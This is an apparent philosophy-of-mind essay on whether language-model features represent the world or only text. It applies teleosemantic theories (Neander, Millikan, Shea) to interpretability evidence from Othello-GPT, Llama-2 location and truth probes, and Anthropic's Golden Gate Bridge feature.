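Williams points out a difficulty with relying on this chain. People often write about things that are absent, imaginary or still to come, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is near the writer. This is a good reason not to give a feature the content *there is a coconut here*. It is a weaker reason to reject more general contents, since people can write accurately about where coconuts grow without having one nearby.

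General facts raise a different problem if information means a change in probability. Canberra was already the capital of Australia when all these texts were written, so no feature could make that fact more or less probable. To find a correlation, we have to compare across countries and cities. A feature that is active when a text is about a country's capital, and inactive when it is about another city, could carry information about which cities are capitals.

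According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), a model's words may be connected to earlier human uses through a history of use inherited from the training data. This connection might also help explain what the model's output means. It could make the word "Canberra" in an answer refer to Canberra, but it wouldn't show that any feature inside the model has the function of tracking the city.

### The argument from pre-training

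The second condition is harder for pre-training to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning to meet it, and claim only that pre-training may be enough "in some limited domains". They note that there are many more ways to describe states of the world than there are states. A model could memorise the token sequences in its training data, or learn the underlying factors that produced them and predict from those. The second strategy needs fewer parameters, much as a single feature for the bridge saved 2,400 connections, and the saving grows with the number of descriptions per state. They infer that training strongly favours internal states that track the underlying factors.

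They support the argument with research by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, who showed that lowering the next-token loss is mathematically equivalent to compressing text more efficiently. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so 0.97 bits is also the average storage needed for "Canberra" or "Sydney" at the end of each sentence. They argue that when the data come from a structured part of the world, the best compression follows the causal structure that produced the data.

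However, the loss does not include the model's size, so an enormous lookup table that gave the same probabilities would have the same loss. Finding underlying factors helps because the model is limited in size and must predict texts it was not trained on. These can be any factors that improve prediction, including a writer's mistaken beliefs and the difference between a reference work and a casual post. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect features that do more than record word sequences, but not to expect most of them to track facts rather than what people say and believe about those facts.

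Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, is the best case for the argument. Which moves are legal depends on which squares are occupied and by whom, so features that track the board help the model predict the next move. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to produce such functions only in limited domains, because games have fixed pieces and explicit rules, while ordinary text has few rigid ones.

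Even in Othello, an accurate list of moves completely determines the board, so a feature that tracks the board also tracks a complicated property of the list. If a scorekeeper wrote down a wrong move, the real board would differ from the one the list implied. The players would continue from the real board, and some of their later moves would be illegal on the implied one. If such errors were common and left enough clues, training could favour a feature that followed the real board. Training on accurate records alone couldn't, because the real board and the implied board would always match.

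Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that examples in a prompt can give a model a temporary function that involves the world. Given several colour names with their numerical codes, a large pre-trained model can often give the code for another colour, and whether its answer is right depends on the colour. The model's weights stay the same, but some research suggests that it processes the examples in a way that works like gradient descent. However, the resulting activations disappear when the model finishes with the text, so it is hard to identify anything that persists because of what it did, which an etiological function requires.

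### Tracking the world as a means

Goldstein and Levinstein write that in pre-training there is "no direct pressure to represent the world nor to represent truth." They see it as an open question whether models come to represent the world as a *means* to their training objective. They reject the argument that a model can't represent the world because it is only trained to predict words, but they leave open exactly what in the world it represents.

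They are right that this argument does not establish its conclusion. On Neander's theory, the toad's cells represent worm-like things even though tracking them is only a means of getting food. Similarly, a model might respond to words as a means of tracking the bridge, and track the bridge as a means of predicting more words. Tracking the bridge can still be a function even though it serves prediction.

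But this defence relies on Neander's theory. Millikan's theory takes the content from the last step, which here is the next words, and Shea's test also favours the text. The fact that the text continues as if the bridge were closed directly explains a successful prediction. The bridge's closure explains it only if we add that the text reflects the closure, so that explanation is mediated.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's *proximate* function, which is to predict the next token, from *ultimate* functions that it performs by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. Prediction would then be the means and accurate description the end. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), a teleosemanticist who takes this view has to show that models have functions directed at particular things in the world, and that representing the world helps them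 perform those functions. The pre-training argument supports the reverse, that accurate description is a means to prediction, because the loss rewards an accurate description only if it improves the prediction.

### Contents about words

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that current models have serious difficulty meeting the selection-history condition. It concludes that the features of pre-trained models represent *co-occurrence statistics*, or how often words appear together. It also argues that a system can understand things without having states directed at the world, so it does not treat this conclusion as a limit on what models can do.

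The conclusion fits the Canberra example, where the best possible prediction matched the frequencies in the texts. But those frequencies are the same whichever text the model is processing, while a feature is active for only some texts. Under Millikan's mapping rules, a sign's content has to vary with the sign, so the model's fixed weights are better candidates than its features for representing the frequencies. A feature's content would be closer to *this is the kind of text in which "Canberra" comes next*.

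Fintan Mallory reaches a similar conclusion for a simpler kind of system. *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a consumer-based theory to one method of producing embeddings. According to its abstract, an earlier talk at Umeå University starts with Tomáš Mikolov's Word2Vec because that system has neither self-attention nor fine-tuning. One version of Word2Vec adjusts a word's embedding so that the system can use it to predict the words that tend to appear nearby.

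On Mallory's account, embeddings are what Millikan calls *pushmi-pullyu* representations, which describe and direct at the same time, as a beaver's splash does. An embedding's descriptive content is a fact about the contexts where the word appears. Changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in those contents, as in honeybees' dances. In an early language model, Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave roughly the numbers for "queen". We can read this as a change in context from words like "he" to words like "she", which need not involve actual kings or queens.

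Mallory's conclusion is convincing for word embeddings, because a word has the same embedding every time it occurs. The embedding for "bridge" is the same whether a text is about an open bridge or a closed one. A large language model's features can vary with the text, so they might track the situation it describes in addition to a word's typical surroundings. Contents about word contexts are therefore no longer the only plausible candidates, although this doesn't show that the situation is real.

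In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's contents may be partly "alien", because its training differs so much from any animal's history. A model might track something useful for prediction that matches no ordinary human concept. The feature that separated reference works from casual posts could be an example, if it actually tracked some mixture of the writer's care, the topic and the punctuation.

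### What the model succeeds at

Williams asks what task a representation helps a system perform. Rats have *place cells*, each most active when the animal is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. On some models of how rats plan a route, the brain uses these relations to find the shortest path to a goal. The match between cells and places explains the rat's success, because a rat with a badly distorted map would go the wrong way more often.

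A text-only model receives and produces text, so it is less clear that it performs any task whose success depends on the world. Williams thinks such models may still represent the world. That depends on whether a match between a model's internal states and the world explains its success or is only a by-product of a match with language.

Pre-training changes a model's weights only according to how well the model predicts the words that a writer used. If a travel guide describes a street that has since closed, the model gets the lowest loss by predicting the old route. When someone later asks the model for directions to a railway station and can't get there because they are wrong, this looks like a failure at a task about the world, but nobody followed the model's directions during pre-training, so such failures had no effect on the weights.

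## Does a theory built for perception apply to features learned from text?

A language model may have a feature that activates when it processes texts about Paris. A long chain connects the city with this feature. People experience the city, form beliefs about it and write sentences, the sentences become tokens, and the tokens activate the feature. Neander and Schulte have rules for choosing one link in such a chain, but they wrote them for sensory and perceptual states.

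According to *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, Neander assumes that most aboutness ultimately derives from sensory and perceptual states, and perhaps from a few core concepts. On this view, a person's concept of Paris is derived. A text-only model has no underived states unless we count tokens as sensory input. Even then, the theory would most naturally cover early features, such as one for a word ending, while a feature for a city would look more like a concept.

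Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models can meet the requirements of teleosemantic theories, including Neander's. They rely on evidence such as Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. But Paris is a harder test, because no collection of texts completely determines the state of the city in the way that a list of moves determines the state of an Othello board.

### Responding to Paris in virtue of its being Paris

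Paris can affect the feature in two ways. It helped cause the training texts that shaped the weights, and it may have helped cause the text the model is processing now. Dretske called the first kind of cause a structuring cause and the second a triggering cause. In Balthazar's example, turning a car's key triggers the start, while the engine's design is a structuring cause of it. CT is about triggering causes, so it requires Paris to have triggered the feature during training, through the text the model was processing at the time, rather than only having shaped the weights.

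Suppose a traveller writes a letter from Paris, the letter ends up in the training data, and the feature becomes active when the model processes the letter. Neander requires only singular causation, so on her account the city has caused that activation.

The "in virtue of" condition is harder to satisfy. If a perfect replica of Paris had stood in its place and people there had written the same text, the feature would have been just as active. If the real Paris had been a small fishing port with another name, and people had described it accurately, the feature would have stayed inactive with the same weights. So the feature responds to a city that people describe in certain ways, not to Paris as such.

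The toad's cells don't respond to worms as such either, but CT still gives them the content that a small elongated thing is moving. By the same reasoning, it would give the feature a content like *a large city with this name, this river and this tower*. CT doesn't give toads or models a content that is about one particular thing and not about a perfect double of it.

CT does not exclude the nearer links in the causal chain either. The feature also responds to tokens, sentences and beliefs, just as the toad's cells respond to light and the state of the retina.

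### Tokens as a means

Neander's distality principle would select the city if responding to the nearer links was useful as a means of responding to the city. Responding to the input tokens was certainly a means of predicting the tokens that come next, because the loss depends on them. But it is hard to say how far back along the causal chain we must go to explain why responding to the input helped.

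This is easier to work out for a feature that tracks one fact about the city. Suppose that half of the small museums in Paris close on Mondays and half on Tuesdays, and that a writer mentions one museum's closing day twice. Each mention matches the writer's belief 90% of the time, and the rest are slips. A model that predicts the second mention from the first is right when both match the belief or both are slips, which has the probability

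0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The model is right 82% of the time whether writers know the closing day or guess it, because the calculation doesn't include the accuracy of their beliefs. But if their words stopped matching their beliefs, the figure would fall to 50%. The response is therefore useful because it tracks the writer's belief, regardless of the museum's actual closing day.

The result changes if two visitors comment independently. Suppose that each visitor's belief is right 90% of the time. Each comment then matches the real closing day 82% of the time, and the two comments agree with the probability

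0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.70.

If the visitors had only guessed, their comments would agree half the time, and the first would not help the model predict the second. It helps only because both visitors found out which day the same museum closes. By Neander's principle, a feature that training favoured for this reason represents the museum's closing day. If both visitors had copied a guidebook, their comments would agree just as often when the guidebook was wrong, and the feature would represent the closing day printed in the guidebook.

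Training data contain texts of all these kinds, and one feature may be useful in all of them. The distality principle therefore gives no general answer for features learned from text. It favours the city as a feature's content to the extent that the feature lowered the loss by connecting the words of people who had found things out for themselves. Researchers could get some evidence about this by switching the feature off and comparing how much the loss rises on texts by one author and on texts by several independent authors.

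### Paraphrase and constancy

Schulte's theory requires a constancy mechanism. Words vary in much the same way as retinal images, since different words can be about the same city and the same word can be about different things.

| Words in the text | What they are about |
|---|---|
| "Paris", in a sentence about the Louvre | the French city |
| "the French capital" | the French city |
| "Pariss", in a hurried message | the French city |
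| "Parigi", in an Italian sentence | the French city |
| "Paris", in a sentence about Texas | a city in Texas |
| "Paris", in a sentence about Helen of Troy | a Trojan prince |

A feature that is active for the first four and not for the last two does much the same job as a constancy mechanism, and some features do stay active across languages. Such a feature is not always accompanied by the same string of tokens, just as a given state of a size detector is not always accompanied by the same visual angle. Training also meets the condition Balthazar adds to Schulte's theory, that the input must have varied during selection. Variation may even be necessary for the feature to form. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* argues that models need so much text partly because a relation, such as Paris being the capital of France, must recur in many different contexts before it becomes stable in the weights.

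Balthazar's main objection also applies to text. He quotes the vision scientist David Brainard, who describes older models of colour constancy as extracting "a summary statistic from the sensor responses" and using it to estimate the colours of surfaces. Such a statistic is a property of the input, and it is present whenever the mechanism correctly detects the colour. For the Paris feature, the statistic might be some pattern in the surrounding words that makes "Seine" and "Louvre" likely to follow. The pattern would probably be complicated, so Schulte's naturalness condition has a better chance of excluding it than it had with the brightest region in a scene.

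However, the writer's thought about Paris lies between the city and the text, so it is closer to the feature than the city is. It is also normally present when someone writes about Paris. If the thought is as natural a cause as the city, the immediacy condition selects the thought, as it selected the insect's redness over its potassium. A feature for a museum being closed would then represent that *the writer thinks* the museum is closed, and the model would not misrepresent anything when a writer sincerely but wrongly reported that the museum was closed.

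Whether thoughts about Paris form a natural type depends on how we group them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* points out that the name makes one person think of the Eiffel Tower, and others of a childhood trip or a political protest. These thoughts may have little in common as events in the brain. If we group them by their physical make-up, we get a long list joined by "or". The naturalness condition would exclude that list, and the city would be the nearest cause the occasions share. But we usually group thoughts by what they are about, and then "a thought about Paris" is a single type. The example of the toad and the insect doesn't help us choose between these groupings, because nothing between the insect and the toad's eye has a content of its own.

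Dretske's proposal about learned signs, which Garson prefers to Schulte's, seems better suited to text, since it isn't limited to one of the senses and allows for new signs. Training can connect a new nickname for Paris to an existing feature, much as the kangaroo rat connects a new smell to rattlesnakes. The rat learns the smell because it occurs with snakes, but training connects the nickname because texts that contain it continue like other texts about Paris. Texts about Lutetia, the Roman town on the same site, continue differently, so a model might use another feature for them even though they are about the same place.

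### How the chains differ

The causal chain from Paris to the feature runs through other minds, but that alone does not prevent the feature from representing the city. A beaver that hears a tail slap also learns about a predator through another animal's perception, and its state can still represent danger. A language model in pre-training is more like an imaginary beaver that was selected only for predicting the next slap. Since the real beaver and the model both depend on other minds, the difference between them lies in what each was selected for.

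*How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu, 2023) argues, mainly from this difference, that language models borrow their connection to the world from people instead of having one of their own. A frog whose detector fires at shadows goes hungry, so selection tests the detector against the world it represents. Training tests a language model against standards for language, and any connection the model has with the world comes from people who have dealt with the world themselves and who write the texts and judge the answers. On this view, teleosemantics was only ever plausible for creatures that selection had tested against their surroundings, though this limit went unstated.

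Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's cells stop firing if the fly goes away. Fires have affected a language model only through texts people wrote about them, so its states don't change when a fire goes out. Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who bring a model trained on Earth. Their use of the word "outside" soon changes, because going outside without protection would kill them. But the model keeps suggesting a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on texts the settlers have written.

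The example shows that training can leave a model badly suited to a new place, but evolution can do the same to an animal. Ganson's mollusc would keep closing its shell at shadows in a habitat without predators. The frog's cells are coupled to flies because a fly in front of the frog can trigger them. Present events in Paris can also trigger a model's feature, if someone there describes them in a message the model receives. This coupling is indirect and depends on the writer's honesty, but it is more than a historical link. Cojocariu's description is correct when no new text arrives, since the model then has only its weights and whatever old text is in its context.

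A model's predictions in pre-training also can't change Paris or the next token, whereas a toad's successful lunge removes a worm. But CT requires only that the cause helped make the response worthwhile, not that the response affects the cause. The pineal gland, for example, has no effect on the sunset. In the museum example, the closing day helped make the response worthwhile when the two visitors commented independently, but not when one writer mentioned it twice.

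Cojocariu compares a language model to a map copied from other maps, which "preserves the geography without visiting the terrain". But a copied map is still a map of the terrain, and it is wrong if it puts a river in the wrong place. Cojocariu could answer that the copy is a map only because people use it as one. The issue would then be whether a model's features can have contents that don't come from its users, rather than whether they are copied.

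### The reply from testimony

People also get much of their connection to the world from others. We know of Aristotle only through texts and people who have read them, yet we can think about him and not just about the texts. Coelho Mollo and Millière made a similar point about enriched uranium, and *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* adds Napoleon, electrons and black holes.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a chain through texts can never reach the world. It is less effective against Neander's assumption that derived content needs underived content to start from. Someone who reads about Aristotle has met other people, listened to teachers and walked through towns. They can use the concepts they gained from those experiences to think of a man who taught in ancient Athens. A text-only model has learned even its concepts of people, teachers and towns from texts. We can borrow many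 of our concepts, but it doesn't follow that a system could borrow all of its concepts.

A defender of the models might say that the writers have the underived content, so the system that borrows from it doesn't need any of its own. This fits well with the view that a community's use of a name determines what the name refers to. It is harder to reconcile with Neander's theory, which seems to start from each creature's own senses.

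Human thoughts about Aristotle are also a problem for CT. No one's ancestors did better because their brains responded to Aristotle. And if a committee had invented him and forged all the texts, readers would have formed the same thoughts. CT would therefore imply that people can't think about Aristotle, which is a good reason to restrict it to perception, as Neander does. For the same reason, we can't conclude that a model's Paris feature represents nothing if it fails to satisfy CT.

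### The meaning of the words

Another approach is to ask what a model's words mean instead of what its features represent. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, attributes to Grindrod the view that how people use a language can determine what words mean, even when nothing determines the content of a mental state.

Gareth Evans's theory of names suggests how this might work. Some speakers have met the person or visited the place a name refers to, and they add to the information that people associate with the name. Others only draw on this information, but they still refer to the person or place when they use the name. Everyone who talks about Aristotle now is a speaker of this second kind, and a language model would be too.

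On Millikan's theory, a word's *stabilising function* is the effect that keeps speakers using it and hearers responding to it. People have kept using "Paris" partly because it helps them talk about Paris. When a model writes "Paris", it continues this history of use, so the word can refer to the city even if the model has no thoughts about Paris.

A simple program that always picks the word that most often follows the previous one might also write "Paris", and it is hard to believe that this program is referring to the city. Supporters of the linguistic approach could answer that a large model's choice of words depends on much more of what led people to use "Paris" in similar texts. But even if the word has a meaning when a large model writes it, the feature behind it might represent Paris, people's beliefs about Paris or a pattern of words. Reynolds also suggests that training on text may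 preserve the effects of people's coordination without making the model part of it.

Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, compares a whole language model with the models that scientists build. He argues that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions that its makers constructed, rather than directly representing the world by linguistic means, and that people mostly use it to generate fictitious examples of that class. This may be right about the model as a whole, but tracking facts about cities could still be part of how it produces suitable text.

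### Profiles of reference and correction

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* argues that even human beings refer to things through a *referential profile* rather than a single link between a word and a thing. A person's profile for Paris includes memories and perceptions of the city and the ability to draw inferences, make distinctions and accept corrections. For example, they can tell Paris from Paris, Texas, and can accept a correction if they call Paris the capital of Germany. A language model has no memories of visiting Paris, but it may have inherited other parts of the profile from texts. The paper describes any resulting reference as derivative and mediated by language.

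A profile describes a model's abilities more fully than a yes or no does. But a model might acquire all the text-based abilities in the profile by tracking what people say about Paris, so having those abilities doesn't show that its features represent the city.

Reynolds focuses more on how a system can correct its errors. An output is *answerable* to Paris to the extent that a mismatch with the facts about Paris can affect what the system produces, accepts or withdraws. Answerability is *derivative* if people corrected their texts against the facts and training preserved the effects of those corrections. It is *live* if a new mismatch can affect the system now, for example because the system can search current records.

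A history that leads back to human texts does not guarantee derivative answerability. In Reynolds's example, a model is trained on propaganda, which its authors adjusted to suit an audience or a party rather than the facts. Similarly, in the museum example, visitors' comments can expose a wrong closing day if the visitors are independent, but not if they all repeat one guidebook.

Two outputs can also mean the same thing but differ in how answerable they are. Reynolds gives the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". If the sentence comes from a calibrated laboratory test, further checks could reveal a mistake. If a text-only model writes it because such numbers are common in similar reports, its connection to the sample is much weaker.

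The account makes testable predictions. Text-only models should do well on facts that many stable texts repeat, and badly on recent events, obscure sources and exact quotations. Access to records should help with missing sources, while having the model compare several of its own answers should mainly make those answers more coherent. Reynolds says it would count against the account if each aid improved every kind of task equally.

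Reynolds doesn't present this as a theory of meaning, and answerability doesn't determine what a feature represents. A model whose feature represents only what people say about a museum could still correct its answer about the opening hours by looking up the current ones. A model whose feature represents the museum itself might go on giving last year's hours if it had no access to new information.

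## What experiments on text-trained models show about the level tracked

To find out whether a model has a feature for a city's latitude, researchers usually start with a probe. If the probe succeeds, they can intervene on the activations to test whether the model uses the information. Neither experiment shows what training selected the feature for. If latitude correlates with something closer to the model in the causal chain, such as the way people write about northern cities, both experiments may give the same result whichever of the two the feature tracks.

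### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. The activations must carry information about the property (*information*), the model must use that information to perform its task (*use*), and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property (*misrepresentation*). A probe that succeeds on new inputs shows that the activations meet the information criterion. To test for use, researchers remove only that information from the activations and check whether the model does worse. To test for misrepresentation, they take an input for which the later layers seem to use the wrong value of the property, correct the activations, and check whether the model does better.

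It is difficult to change one piece of information in a model and leave everything else unchanged. BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave" in the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". Suppose researchers remove the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT then gives the two verbs equal probability. BERT seems to have used that information, but the change might also have damaged information about the sentence's grammatical structure, which could explain the result. Harding therefore requires that probes for all other properties give nearly the same results before and after the change, though she expects researchers to relax this requirement in practice.

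Researchers cannot meet her requirement if a fact and its usual wording match in every example, because no change to the activations could then remove information about one without also removing information about the other. They first need examples in which the two differ. They also have to decide what counts as the model doing worse. Williams points out that Harding is content to stipulate the model's task. An experimenter who scores a model's answers against an atlas is assuming that its task concerns the world.

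Other criteria for representation leave the same question open. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* requires a probe for beliefs to be accurate and the model's behaviour to get worse as those beliefs become less accurate. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) requires the information to help the system behave in ways that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt. Yetman argues that language models have representations, but takes no position on whether these represent text or the world.

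### Boards that the moves determine

Kenneth Li and colleagues intervened on Othello-GPT in 2022, after their probes had recovered the board. Goldstein and Levinstein give a simplified example of the method, in which one number in the activations is 1 when a square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. Researchers change the 1 to −1 and see whether the model now predicts moves that would be legal if the square were white. The real interventions had this effect. Some of them produced boards that ordinary play can't reach, as *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) notes, so the model can't have been recalling what usually followed those boards in its training data.

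The original probes were nonlinear, so they might have computed the board themselves, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues removed much of this doubt by using linear probes, which only add up weighted activations. These probes succeeded when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty".

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares both kinds of label with a simple baseline. In Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own colour. The baseline uses who placed each disc but ignores every flip. With the labels "black" and "white", the baseline gets about 80% of squares right and a linear probe gets only about 75%. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the baseline gets 81% and a linear probe gets 98.6%. The activations therefore contain the results of the flips, in the form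 most useful for predicting the next player's move. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extends the finding to seven language models, which all learned the board layout, with accuracies of up to 99%.

Othello is a poor test of whether a model tracks the board or its proximal rival, a property of the move list, because an accurate list determines the board. But researchers can still test how much of the board a model uses. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained models on a small number of labelled move lists. A model that represents a game by its board should give the same label to any two lists that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the usual design for language models) scored 0.70 for this consistency after pre-training on Othello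 and 0.71 without it. Four other kinds of network improved with pre-training. But all five became worse at telling different boards apart, and the transformer's score for this fell from 0.84 to 0.62.

The models tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained one kind of network to output the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. We would expect this if the loss had shaped the features, since the loss depends only on the next move. The result gives some support to a content like *a board on which these moves are legal*. The success of Garg's probe is compatible with this, because a probe can find everything the activations contain, while further training may use only part of it.

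Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on the positions of simulated planets, which it learned to predict almost perfectly. They then trained it further to give the force on each planet, which should be proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. When they searched for a formula that fitted the model's answers, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was right. Three of them didn't involve distance at all. This is a problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that successful prediction favours states that track the factors behind the data. They could reply that their argument concerns the best possible compression, and that a model can predict orbits very well without reaching it.

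### Places and dates in Llama-2

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for a map of the world inside Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They gave the models the names of places, trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates from the activations at the end of its name, and tested the probes on other names. They did the same for the dates of historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines. They reported the results as R², the share of the variation in the coordinates or dates that the predictions account for.

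Some of this success comes from spelling. A program could roughly locate a place from a name like "Iowa's Dallas County", even if it had processed no other text. Garg therefore trained simple programs to predict the same coordinates and dates from short sequences of letters in the names.

| Names | R² from spelling | Probe, smaller Llama-2 | Probe, larger Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
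| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Works of entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

For places worldwide, the spelling of the names leaves 0.39 of the variation in location unexplained, and the probe on the larger model accounts for 0.30 of that 0.39, or 77%. Spelling alone therefore can't explain the worldwide result, but it could explain the result for New York City, where it predicts locations about as well as the activations do.

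Besides spelling, the activations might reflect another proximal cause, how people write about places. The names of neighbouring towns often occur together in the texts that Llama-2 learned from, and Garg's programs had no access to those texts, so their results don't rule this out. A map based on joint mentions should differ from a geographical map in some regions. For example, it should place London and New York too close to each other, because people often mention them together. The size and direction of a probe's errors could therefore be more informative than its overall score.

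Chen and colleagues (2023) intervened on two other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Their probes identified directions in the activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they pushed the activations away from a city's true position, the models became much worse at naming the country it is in. Pushing them towards the true position helped only slightly. Williams has two reservations about this experiment. Chen and colleagues scored the answers against the facts, although the models had only learned to predict text. They also tested only for a match with real geography, not with patterns in how people use place names.

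Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that a language model works out a country's capital partly by adding a particular list of numbers to its activations, which changes "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they added the same numbers as the model was about to answer "China", it answered "Beijing" instead, though in 37% of cases the intervention had no effect. This result has the same limitation, because the numbers could stand for the relation between a country and its capital or for the relation between two words in sentences about capitals.

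Williams suggests an experiment that could separate these possibilities. Researchers would adjust the activations in one layer to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and in a separate trial adjust them to match the pairs of words that occur together most often. The results could differ for Nigeria, because its capital is Abuja but people often mention the country with Lagos. For a model that has only been pre-trained, researchers would measure how well it predicts the next token. If, in some layer, matching the real capitals improved prediction more than matching the common word pairs, the model would seem to use the facts as a step towards its prediction. It might, for example, first find the right capital and then allow for the chance that the writer will name the wrong one.

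### One feature for many words

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the feature as responding to many descriptions of the bridge, in different languages, and to pictures of it. It activated most strongly only when the bridge was present in the input, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude answered a question about its own physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

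This feature can't represent a particular string of words, because so many different strings activate it. The best proximal alternative to the bridge itself is the topic, with the content *this input is about the Golden Gate Bridge*. That content would also cover text in every language and, since Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, pictures. The intervention is compatible with this reading, because a model that treated every text as being about the bridge would keep returning to the bridge, as Claude did.

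Beckmann and Queloz consider a related objection. Any model that predicts data from a complex process will have internal variables that correlate with parts of that process, so finding a variable that correlates with the bridge doesn't show that it is about the bridge. They answer that the feature affects what the model does, and that training can give it the function of representing something. But the experiment tested only the feature's effects. Its function might be to detect the topic, because that is what helps the model predict the next words.

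More recently, Tarng and colleagues (2025) found a feature for eyes that responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in the text face ":)", and to lines of computer code that draw eyes. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tested the effect of vocabulary under controlled conditions by training a model on ordinary Othello games and on games with scrambled tokens for the squares. The probes for the two kinds of game had a similarity of only 0.03, but rotating the space of activations raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled probes. The model had learned the same structure twice, once for each vocabulary. But the pattern of moves was also the same in both vocabularies, so features that don't depend on particular tokens may still track something in the text.

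### Probes for truth

In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes could tell true statements from false ones in Llama-2's activations. Garg checked whether the wording alone could show which statements were true. For most sets of statements, programs that used only words and letter sequences did little better than guessing. But the programs were right at least 97% of the time for statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, so a probe's success on those statements alone is little evidence that it detects truth rather than wording.

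The results are more impressive when a probe trained on one subject is tested on another. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on the statements about numbers and tested them on translations from Spanish. The probes were right 97% of the time and Garg's program 49%, so wording doesn't explain the result.

But a probe can also find the wrong property. A probe on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, trained only on "larger than" statements, was right about 7% of "smaller than" statements. A probe that detected whether the first number was bigger would do about this badly, because the first number is bigger in true "larger than" statements and in false "smaller than" statements. Training on both kinds of statement avoids the problem.

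If a feature doesn't track truth, the main proximal alternative is that it tracks what people generally accept. Almost everyone who writes about the size of numbers or the meaning of common Spanish words gets them right, so a feature for accepted statements would do as well on these tests as a feature for true ones.

### Separating text from fact

Sometimes the distant thing that a probe seems to detect doesn't exist. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and social class from a chatbot's activations. Language models playing different kinds of users had written the conversations, so there were no real users. The probes were right at least 94% of the time, and Garg found that a program using only the wording did about equally well. These results show only that the activations carry information about the kind of person the text suggests, though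 the activations may carry information about real users in other conversations.

MetaOthello comes closer to altering the link between text and fact, because the same list of moves can produce different boards. Chawla and colleagues trained a model on ordinary Othello and on a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. Many lists are legal in both games, and on those the model split its predictions almost evenly between moves legal only in ordinary Othello and moves legal only in the variant. By changing activations in a few parts of the network, the researchers could reduce the ordinary game's share from 48% to 1%, or raise it to 68%.

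A variant that removes trapped discs and lets players move next to any of their own pieces produced a clearer difference. After about 12 moves, almost no random game of this variant still looks like a possible game of ordinary Othello, so when a list of that length fits both games, the model predicts best by treating the game as ordinary. On such lists, probes for the ordinary board got 99% of squares right, while probes for the variant's board got only 67% right. If the list came from the variant, the model would have the wrong board, which is an error if its features represent the actual board but not if they represent the most probable board given the text.

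None of the studies of places, landmarks or truth described above tested cases where common belief differs from fact, or retrained a model on text whose link to the facts had been altered. A simulated world would allow both tests. Suppose researchers generate texts about thousands of villages, each with a clean or a foul well. The texts include villagers' opinions of the water and mention who falls ill. In most villages people are right about the well, but in some they believe a false rumour that a foul well is clean. The researchers train a probe on the villages without rumours and apply it to the others.

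| What the feature tracks | Probe's answer where people wrongly trust the well | What changes when researchers alter the feature |
|---|---|---|
| What villagers believe | clean | predictions of what villagers say |
| The state of the well | foul | predictions of who falls ill |

The researchers could then train a new model on the same texts with the illnesses assigned at random. If the original feature formed because the state of the well helped to predict illness, the new model should either lack that feature or have one that follows the villagers' beliefs instead. This experiment would give better evidence about function than a probe or an intervention, because it changes what training could reward. It still couldn't rule out the proximal content *the text contains signs of a foul well*, since a text-trained model can detect a foul well only through such signs.

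Real text is harder to use because it often contains corrections. A feature that correctly marks a popular misconception as false might be tracking what a minority of careful writers say. To rule this out, researchers could train a model only on texts written before some discovery and look for a feature that matches the later finding instead of what everyone believed at the time. Agreement among writers couldn't explain such a match, but a match would be possible only if the fact had left other traces in the texts.

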